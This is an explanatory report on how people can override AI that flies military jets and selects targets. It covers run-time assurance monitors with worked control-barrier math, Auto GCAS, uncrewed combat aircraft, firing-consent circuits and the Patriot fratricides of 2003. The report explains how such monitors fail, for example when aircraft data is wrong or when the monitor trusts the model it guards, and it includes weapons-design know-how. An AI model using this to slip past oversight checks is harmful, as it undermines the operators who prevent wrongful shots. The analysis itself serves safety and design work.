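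NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is a subcontractor, so it could apply to the maker of the jet's AI model even if another company built the jet. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year where the relationship is necessary for national security, for instance for testing or a mission-critical use. They must report each exception within 30 days to two of the President's assistants.

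A canceled contract can harm the mission as much as a supplier's withdrawal, because either way the program loses the people who know how to retrain the jet's model. A one-year exception gives the program time to find a replacement, but a new model would need its own security evidence and tests, and possibly another senior review if it changed how the weapon behaves.

The government's answer is to use more suppliers. The memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. The White House also points to agreements that the department announced in May with eight AI companies for use on its classified networks. Having more suppliers helps most with general-purpose tools, where staff can switch models.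 Additional chatbot suppliers do not provide a backup for the escort jet's recognition model, which has to work with the jet's cameras, radar and processor.

Supplier control became a practical issue in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow certain military uses of its AI and the Pentagon excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. The dispute has gone to court, so a program office should check the latest orders before deciding whether it can use the company's models.

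NSPM-11 sets out the government's side of the wider argument, though it does not name Anthropic. The White House wants forces to have AI tools that are "available when they matter most" and makes the military chain of command responsible for their use. If a company can veto particular missions, a commander may not know until late in planning whether a tool is available, and the company does not answer to voters for the result.

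There are also reasons to let suppliers set limits. A developer may know that its model is unreliable at a certain task and can refuse to let it be used for that. A limit written into a contract at the start is also much less dangerous to a mission than an unexpected shutdown. If a supplier refuses at that stage to let its model select targets, the program can choose another model before it builds the jet, which it can't do if the refusal comes during a war.

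NSPM-11's ban on disabling or degrading AI mainly addresses unexpected shutdowns. The memorandum also bans the ability to "prevent use of" a system, which makes it less clear how it treats a company that openly refuses a use before signing a contract. This clause may cover only systems that forces already depend on. A broader reading could make any usage limit a problem, which might drive away some of the suppliers that the government wants as alternatives.

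Anthropic's relationship with the security agencies may also be more mixed than its exclusion suggests. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), which summarized the memorandum three days after its signing, mentioned an arrangement between the National Security Agency and Anthropic engineers to help evaluate and protect commercial models. The article gave no details or source. If the report is accurate, at least one part of the Pentagon still found the company's expertise useful, and the memorandum's exceptions for testing and threat intelligence could allow such work.

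## How is an override built into an aircraft or a weapon?

For AI that flies an aircraft, engineers have a well-developed override method called run-time assurance, in which a monitor replaces unsafe commands. No equivalent exists for AI that picks targets, so designers rely instead on limits that a computer can measure and on a person's consent to fire.

### A monitor between the AI and the controls

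Suppose a second trained model on board flies the escort jet. Nobody can test this model in every situation it might encounter, so the designers need protection that works even when the model is wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "primary controller" for the part that engineers can't fully verify, which can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.

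On the escort jet, the following cycle would repeat many times a second:

1. The flying model proposes a command, such as "descend at 30 meters per second".
2. The monitor works out where that command would take the jet.
3. If the jet could still recover from there, the command goes to the controls unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, a switch sends a backup controller's command instead, such as "level the wings and climb".
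5. The flying model gets control back once the danger has passed.

The monitor must check whether the jet can still recover, and step in while it can. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. A car can avoid a crash by braking to a halt, but a jet has to keep moving, so its backup maneuver might end in a circle at a safe height.

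Engineers can calculate the whole safe region in advance and store it on the jet. The onboard computer then has little to do, but the calculation is very hard for a complex aircraft, and the result is often too conservative. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup maneuver during flight and check that it ends safely. This works better in changing surroundings, but the prediction is more likely to be wrong when the maneuver is long.

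Designers also decide when the model flying the jet gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the jet is safe, it may cause the same danger again, and control can flip back and forth between the model and the backup. The backup can instead keep control until the jet reaches a set condition or a person has looked at the problem.

The method's main advantage is that the monitor doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers verify the monitor and the backup, which are much simpler, and don't have to repeat that work each time they retrain the primary controller. But the monitor protects only against the dangers that someone programmed it to detect. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the method adds to confidence in the primary controller but can't substitute for that confidence.

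The monitor normally acts by itself, but a person can use the same switch. The survey describes a human supervisor who can turn the monitor off, change its sensitivity or trigger the backup maneuver by hand. On the escort jet, a "break off" button could select the backup maneuver regardless of the flying model's output.

### The mathematics of a safe descent

A switch replaces the whole command, which can make an aircraft lurch. A filter changes the command as little as it can. The designers first choose a function h(x), where x stands for the jet's state, such as its position and speed. The jet is in the safe set when h(x) is at least 0. The filter then looks for the command u that is closest to the AI's command and meets one condition:

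minimize (u − u_AI)², subject to dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command, and a is a positive number the designers choose. Well inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. At the edge, h is 0 and the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h may not fall any further.

Let h be the jet's height in meters above a floor that it must not cross, and let the command be a descent rate v. Height falls at the rate v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ a·h. If a is 0.1 per second and the AI keeps asking for a descent of 30 meters per second, the filter responds as follows:

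| Height above the floor | Fastest descent allowed | Descent the jet makes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 50 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 300 m | 30 m/s | 30 m/s |
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The jet follows the AI's commands until it descends to 300 meters above the floor. Below that, it sinks more and more slowly, reaching about 110 meters after ten seconds and 41 meters after twenty. In theory, it never reaches the floor.

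The example assumes that the jet can change its descent rate instantly, but a diving jet has momentum, so its controls change the rate only gradually. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this kind of filter needs an h whose rate of change depends directly on the command. If the command is an acceleration, height alone doesn't work as h, because an acceleration takes time to change the descent rate.

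The solution is to subtract the height that the jet needs to pull out of its dive. If the jet can reduce its descent rate by at most A meters per second every second, then:

h = height − v²/(2A)

With A = 20 and a dive at 200 meters per second, the jet needs 1,000 meters to level out. At 900 meters above the floor, h is −100, and no command can keep the jet from crossing the floor.

The value of a determines how early the filter intervenes. If c is the commanded change in descent rate per second, then dh/dt = −v(1 + c/A). In the same dive, the filter stops the AI from diving any faster at 3,000 meters if a = 0.1, but not until 1,200 meters if a = 1. A switch could act as late as just above 1,000 meters. A low value of a gives a smoother flight, but it could also make the jet break off a legitimate chase long before the ground is a real threat.

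### When the machine overrides the pilot

Since the fall of 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a run-time assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a jet is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the controller it overrides is the human pilot.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. If the two meet, it flies the maneuver itself, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

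The engineers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find that point, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground from various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the jet could still avoid hitting the ground. If the system steps in later than that, pilots are unlikely to find it a nuisance.

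In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, who was flying nearby, saw the dive and radioed him to recover when the jet was at 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000. At about the time of the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and leveled the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

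The instructor noticed the danger early and made the right decision, but he could act only through a man who was unconscious. A pilot supervising the escort jet is in the same position if the jet can't carry out a command. Even with good judgment and a working radio, a supervisor needs a path from the command to the controls that bypasses whatever has failed.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and the total may have risen since. Hobbs works at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some of those pilots might have recovered by themselves, but the pilot in the 2016 case almost certainly would not have.

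Auto GCAS can overrule the pilot's ordinary flying, but the pilot can interrupt its maneuver, start one by hand, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. The system therefore gives way to a deliberate human decision but still acts when the pilot's input is dangerous or absent. This makes sense for a pilot in the cockpit, who can see the ground. It may be wrong for a remote pilot whose picture is two seconds old, so the escort jet's designers might let the ground monitor overrule even a deliberate command to dive.

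According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refueling, and when a system it relies on has failed. Without this last rule, a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull toward the ground.

This ranking helped persuade pilots to leave the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary maneuver would probably make pilots switch it off and lose its protection. Designers of a weapon monitor face a harder trade-off. If the monitor blocks too many legitimate shots, pilots will want to disable it, but if it lets one wrong shot through, bystanders may die.

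### AI at the controls with a pilot on board

The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has rebuilt for experiments, reverses these roles by letting AI fly while people on board stand ready to take over. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reported in 2024 that its teams had made 21 test flights with machine-learning agents between December 2022 and September 2023. The flights ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

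DARPA's teams began with defensive maneuvers before letting the AI attack. In head-on passes, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA ran the program, and its claim doesn't cover takeovers on the other flights.

Over the 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 per flight. Engineers can't fully verify that much new code between flights. The teams could move so quickly partly because the safety pilots protected the aircraft however the software changed. On an aircraft with nobody inside, a verified monitor would have to provide that protection.

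These flights are encouraging evidence that AI can fly close to another aircraft without breaking its limits, but much weaker evidence for remote override. A safety pilot feels the jet move, sees the other aircraft through the canopy and needs no radio link to take the controls. The escort jet's pilot has none of these advantages. The X-62A has since used AI and an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 trainer playing an enemy, according to the defense news site TWZ.

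### The Air Force's uncrewed fighters

The closest real counterparts to the escort jet are the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. The Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 aircraft from this first phase by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

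When news reports call these jets "semi-autonomous", they are mostly describing how the jets fly. What counts under the Pentagon's weapons directive is who selects the targets.

The Air Force keeps the software that plans and carries out the mission separate from the aircraft. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of common rules owned by the government, lets one company's mission software run on another company's jet. Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase, as saying the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

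Helfrich was talking about competition between suppliers, but the separation could also help with override. If the mission software is a distinct part with a defined connection to the flight controls, engineers can more easily disconnect it while the jet keeps flying. Whether the CCA's operators have a switch for this is not public.

In one early flight, an operator turned on the YFQ-42A's autonomy mode from a console on the ground and then sent the jet "mission-level commands" for more than four hours, according to a company statement summarized in Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Such a command might be "patrol this area", with the software working out the turns. This makes it practical for a busy pilot to direct a jet, but it isn't manual control. If the software misinterpreted the order, the operator would need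 to send a clearer one or have another way to control the jet.

In October 2026 the Air Force moved this kind of control into a cockpit when a crewed F-22 directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). How well a fighter pilot can supervise a second aircraft in combat is a separate question that depends on attention and reaction time.

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot that miscalculated the jet's weight and center of gravity, and resumed flights after changing the software. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for this aircraft.

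According to the company, the autopilot was at fault, not the mission software or any choice of target, so switching off the mission software would probably not have saved the jet. The accident also points to a weakness in run-time assurance, since a monitor depends on accurate data about how its aircraft will respond. In the earlier dive, the jet could slow its descent by 20 meters per second every second and needed 1,000 meters to level out. If the jet weighed 25% more than the figure the monitor used, that rate would fall to about 14 and the jet would need more than 1,400 meters, so the monitor would step in too late even with no error in its software.

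The two jets also fired their first missiles in 2026. The YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in the summer, and the YFQ-42A launched one from its internal bay at China Lake, California, in November (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The YFQ-42A's target existed only as digital data (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*), so the shot tested whether the jet could launch a missile safely, not whether it could tell an enemy from an airliner.

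Before the launch, the Air Force flew the YFQ-42A with inert missiles attached. Its press release, which Rogoway quotes, lists "ensuring operator commands were executed precisely by the platform" among the aims. Testers also checked the data link between the jet and the weapon. An abort after launch would need such a link. Rogoway does not mention an abort test, but the Air Force may have run one without announcing it.

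Both types were due to join Emerald Flag in December, their first large exercise and a new chance to see how they work with crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). For override, the most useful things to watch would be how many jets one pilot supervises and what happens when that pilot changes an order halfway through an attack.

Testers have shown that operators can direct the CCA jets from the ground and from a cockpit. They have not published what an abort command does, how long it takes, or whether the pilot's command overrides the software's when the two conflict. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation, because an enemy could use those details, but without them outsiders cannot judge the override.

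### What a formula cannot check

Run-time assurance works for flight because designers can write the danger as a formula. The jet can measure its height, speed and distance from another aircraft, and designers can use physics to predict how these will change. They have no such formula for whether a target is lawful. That depends on whether the object is military, whether its crew is trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, none of which the jet's sensors measure directly.

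A designer could try to get around this by defining h as the recognition model's confidence that the target is an enemy bomber, minus 0.95, and letting the jet fire only when h is at least 0. But the monitor would then depend on the same model it is supposed to guard against. If the model is 97% confident that an airliner is a bomber, h is 0.02 and the monitor allows the shot. The height formula doesn't have this problem because height comes from instruments that engineers can check independently.

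Engineers also can't easily prove that the model is right. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, notes that small changes in a model's input may produce "chaotic changes in output". It adds that there is usually no formal theory to guarantee how a model will behave.

A second recognition model could check the first, which helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each mislabels two in every 1,000 airliners. If their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same airliner only about four times in a million. But if engineers trained both on the same pictures, the same odd camera angle may fool both, and they could both be wrong about close to two in 1,000. An enemy decoy designed to fool one may also fool the other.

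Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will work acceptably "while operating within its defined scope". This is a more modest aim than proving that every target is lawful. It gives designers something they can build, because they can write a formula for many of the conditions under which people tested the model and judged an attack acceptable, though not for a lawful target.

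### Limits the jet can measure

For the escort jet, the designers could combine four limits. The jet would release a missile only if it met all of them.

| Limit | What the computer checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic box | Where the missile would hit | An airliner enters the box |
| Time limit | When the missile would hit | The situation changes before time runs out |
| Target class | The model's label, speed and radio signals | The target looks and behaves like an enemy |
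| Release consent | Whether the pilot has approved this target | The pilot approves a wrong label |

A geographic box is similar to the safety limits on flight. The monitor needs to check where the missile would hit rather than where the target is now. If an enemy fighter is flying toward the edge of the box at 250 meters per second and the missile needs 40 seconds to reach it, the fighter will cover 10 kilometers before impact, so the jet should hold its fire if the fighter is less than 10 kilometers from the edge. If false satellite signals could shift the jet's estimate of its own position by up to 5 kilometers, the designers should add 5 kilometers to that distance.

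Boxes can also conflict with other limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same moment. A design with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. That is clearly the right choice near an empty range, but it might not be at a national border. Designers have to rank the limits in advance or build one monitor that considers them together.

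The weapons directive already requires confidence that a weapon will respect its commander's limits of time and area. How long a permission should last depends on how fast the surroundings can change. An airliner flying at 250 meters per second covers 300 kilometers in 20 minutes. A commander who permits attacks for 20 minutes would have to know about every airliner within 300 kilometers of the permitted area to be sure none could enter it. For a two-minute permission, the distance is 30 kilometers. Shorter permissions are safer, but the pilot has to keep renewing them, which is impossible if an enemy is jamming the link.

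Target classes restrict what the jet may attack. A list containing only "enemy fighters" relies on the recognition model's label, so the designers should add criteria that other instruments can measure. For instance, they could forbid attacks on anything flying slower than the speed of sound. This would protect today's airliners even if the model mislabeled them, but it would also protect enemy bombers and fighters that stay subsonic. The designers could also forbid attacks on aircraft that transmit a civil identification code. An enemy could imitate the code, so a program would have to decide how much of its own tanker's protection to give up to protect civil aircraft.

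Release consent builds a person's approval into the firing circuit. The pilot selects a target, and the cockpit sends an electronic permission that specifies one track and expires after perhaps 30 seconds. The recognition model can send a firing request but can't release the missile itself. A small processor, separate from the one that runs the model, checks the permission and the other limits, and connects the missile's release circuit only if everything matches.

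The details of the permission matter because tracking software can confuse one aircraft with another. Suppose the pilot approves an attack on track 12, an enemy fighter, and an airliner then crosses behind it. The software may reassign the number 12 to the airliner. If the permission contains only the number, it now applies to the airliner, and the jet attacks an aircraft that no person selected. The processor should therefore cancel the permission if the target's position jumps, its speed changes implausibly or its label changes.

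This arrangement applies run-time assurance to weapon release, with "hold fire" as the backup. In one way it is easier to build than the flight version, because a missile on its rail doesn't need a maneuver to keep it safe. But the check has to happen before launch, since the missile may not accept an abort command afterwards.

The pilot may also want to change the limits during a mission. A sensible design would accept any authentic command that shrinks the box or shortens the time, but require more proof before increasing either. A mistaken or forged command would then be more likely to restrict the jet too much than too little.

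If an airliner strays into the box during the permitted time, sends no civil code and is classified by the model as a bomber, a rule against firing on subsonic targets might save it. Otherwise, only the pilot can, by refusing the shot. Each added limit makes this combination rarer but also makes the jet less useful as an escort, so program managers will be tempted to remove the limits that block the most shots and rely more on the pilot to refuse wrong ones.

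## Can a person step in fast enough and well enough?

A pilot who has to refuse wrong shots needs time to act and a reason to doubt the machine. Time alone is not enough, as in 2003, when a US Army crew had about a minute to decide and still shot down an allied aircraft.

### Ten seconds for four decisions

The figures in this example are invented. The escort jet is protecting a tanker when it detects a missile 9 kilometers away, closing at 300 meters per second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. The jet has to launch its own interceptor at least 10 seconds before then, or the interceptor will get there too late. The onboard software needs 8 seconds to classify the object, and the radio link needs 2 seconds to carry the picture to the pilot and the answer back. The pilot gets what remains:

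30 − 10 − 8 − 2 = 10 seconds

If four objects appear at once, that is 2.5 seconds for each. Small changes in the situation make a large difference:

| Situation | Time until arrival | Time for the pilot | Time per object, if there are four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 9 km, closing at 300 m/s | 30 s | 10 s | 2.5 s |
| Detected at 12 km | 40 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Software classifies in 4 s instead of 8 s | 30 s | 14 s | 3.5 s |
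| Missile closes at 600 m/s | 15 s | None | None |

Detecting the missile 3 kilometers farther away doubles the time the pilot has to respond, while doubling the software's speed adds only 4 seconds. Against the faster missile, the jet would have to launch before the pilot could respond.

If the pilot runs out of time to decide, a jet that needs approval to fire lets the missile hit the tanker, while one that fires unless the pilot objects may shoot down a friendly aircraft it has mistaken for a missile. The need for speed is therefore a common argument for more autonomy, but responding faster does not prevent that mistake.

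### A minute to stop a mistake

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. It fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In 2003 Patriot classified targets with programmed rules, but its crews had much the same job as the escort jet's pilot.

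*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentifying a target is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on the mode after Patriot used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

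John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, had warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper. His account is partly about how he was proved right, which could bias it, but the official inquiries support much of it.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The Patriot system sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defense.

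The Patriot crew could have avoided shooting down the Tornado by waiting. The British board found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was about to hit them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

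The symbol showed the crew the system's conclusion but not how weak the evidence for it was. Patriot's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, far more than the known threat from Iraq, and an aircraft making an ordinary descent could meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than one minute to decide.

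The crew also could not easily check with anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that a machine was in charge.

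*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board, by contrast, named eight contributory factors, including Patriot's criteria, its rules of engagement and its crews' training. The British account is more useful for designing an override, because identification equipment will sometimes fail and the crew has to be able to cope.

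### The order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby to give people a chance to check again before firing. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defense command center, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet, also took it for a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident". The summary did not explain why they were all wrong.

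Hawley blames radar interference, which produced a false ballistic missile track. By his account, the tactical director at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

The Post's report says the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley agrees that an order from the center led to the launch, but he does not agree that the director intended it. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because the workaround had made a routine command launch missiles. A pilot might make the same mistake if the escort jet had a "ready" button that fired a missile whenever its autonomous mode was on.

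Patriot's operators could also abort a missile in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The second battery's confirmation also shows the limits of asking another person. A colleague who sees the same wrong label adds confidence but very little information, as does a second model trained on the same pictures.

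### Why a rare error was enough

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that distrusted every warning might have let one through.

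The trouble was the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Suppose Patriot detects all nine missiles and mistakes a fraction f of the sorties for missiles. The share of its warnings that are real is then:

9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Sorties that Patriot mistakes for a missile | False warnings | Share of warnings that are real |
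|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | About 2 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

The first row is close to what happened, since two of the eleven American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. Although the row is a simplification, because Patriot did not observe every sortie, it shows that a system can be wrong about one friendly flight in 20,000 and still be wrong in almost one engagement out of five.

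A crew can't easily learn from experience how often a missile warning is wrong. Most operators would see the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks, which is a good reason to trust it in general but a poor reason to trust a particular warning. The escort jet's program should therefore tell pilots how often a warning is wrong in the airspace where they will fly, as well as how often the model is right overall.

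The board also criticized the wider air defense network. The encrypted identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and Patriot, warning aircraft and Navy ships did not share a reliable picture of the sky. The board called for more operator control over Patriot, a change that would require new software, displays and training.

### Why supervisors trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, warns that in national security this bias can lead to accidents and even unintended conflict. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and military air defense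 to show that automation bias can affect otherwise knowledgeable people.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who explained the 2023 weapons directive to reporters.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a preregistered experiment to see who tends to distrust AI and who tends to rely on it too much. They gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had help from either a human or an AI, and the researchers described the helper as highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge tended toward automation bias, and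 this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the helper also affected the results.

This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make pilots trust it more without making them better at catching its errors. But the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a short course would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public who faced no real danger. Behavioral experiments on automation bias in military settings are very rare, and the size of the effect in trained operators is largely unknown.

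Supervisors can also lose track of the situation before anything goes wrong. Hawley cites research showing that people who have been watching a machine do a task are slower to detect a problem and to take over. The Army general who asked for a study of the Patriot crews described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Requiring an operator's approval does not by itself ensure that the operator exercises judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. The delegation therefore argued that control over every action isn't the same as judgment, and that automation can sometimes carry out human judgment better. Its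 point about reflexive approval also counts against any program that treats an approval button as sufficient.

### Is the operator the right place to look?

The causes of automation bias may lie in how a system was bought and designed, long before an operator uses it. *Machine Failing* (2024) links the Patriot shootdowns to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Its other cases include the Navy's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner and the 2017 collision between the USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review noted that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators.

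Hawley largely agrees. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a study in which his team at the Army Research Laboratory blamed "undisciplined automation" as well as automation bias. Patriot's designers had automated every function they could and left people to monitor the result. The crews did what the Army had trained them to do, so replacing them with others trained the same way would probably have changed little.

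*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes this argument further. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system enters service, and it calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's history supports only part of this. The Army added a control after 2003 that stopped automatic firing, so oversight can improve after a system enters service. But the hasty standby arrangement, also a change to a weapon already in service, contributed to the second shootdown. Changing a control during a war is worse than designing it well beforehand.

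### Can better training and displays restore control?

The Air Force first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defense, without specific approval from its own controllers. This probably reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but waiting for approval is often too slow against a ballistic missile. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, and fortunately no more ballistic missiles arrived. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

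The Army later added Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot engages a track. This is better than the standby arrangement because a general order to get ready no longer works as permission to fire. If Hawley's account of the order is right, Weapon Safe would probably have helped with the F/A-18. It would have helped much less with the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed the system's label and chose to fire.

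That crew needed a display that showed them reasons for doubt. On the escort jet, the display could show "possible missile, descending, no identification reply" beside the pictures, instead of a single missile symbol. It could also show how many friendly aircraft are expected nearby. Both changes seem sensible, but the Patriot evidence is stronger on the need for them than on whether they work. More information also takes longer to read, which matters when the pilot has 2.5 seconds.

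The British inquiry also led the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command to recommend a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, and he wanted each crew to check its aircraft's identification signal with a controller after takeoff. A crew that knows its signal has failed can follow the procedures for that situation, which leaves the people on the ground with one less error to catch.

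The case for training is stronger, though the evidence is limited. Hawley's team developed a course in which expert Patriot operators coached soldiers from a working unit through difficult cases. Hawley reported that the course worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it, but his own team had designed it, and he gave no figures for errors before and after. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

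Training did change in other ways, as crews began to practice incidents like those of 2003 and to question the system's labels. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer, and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes kept appearing in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester also found that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

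Better training could help, but it is unclear how much. Hawley writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. Developing expertise takes years, and the extreme situations in which people most need it are hard to reproduce in a simulator. He still thinks heavy automation is clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack, and that people can also cause failures by intervening too much. He does not conclude that the military should give up such weapons.

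The simplest proposal is to limit the number of vehicles per person. If four escort jets each send their pilot one decision at the same moment, the pilot has 2.5 seconds for each, while a pilot with two jets has 5 seconds. But a rule that counts only vehicles would miss much of the problem, because one jet that detects four objects creates the same load as four jets that detect one each. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had one battery but up to 50 tracks.

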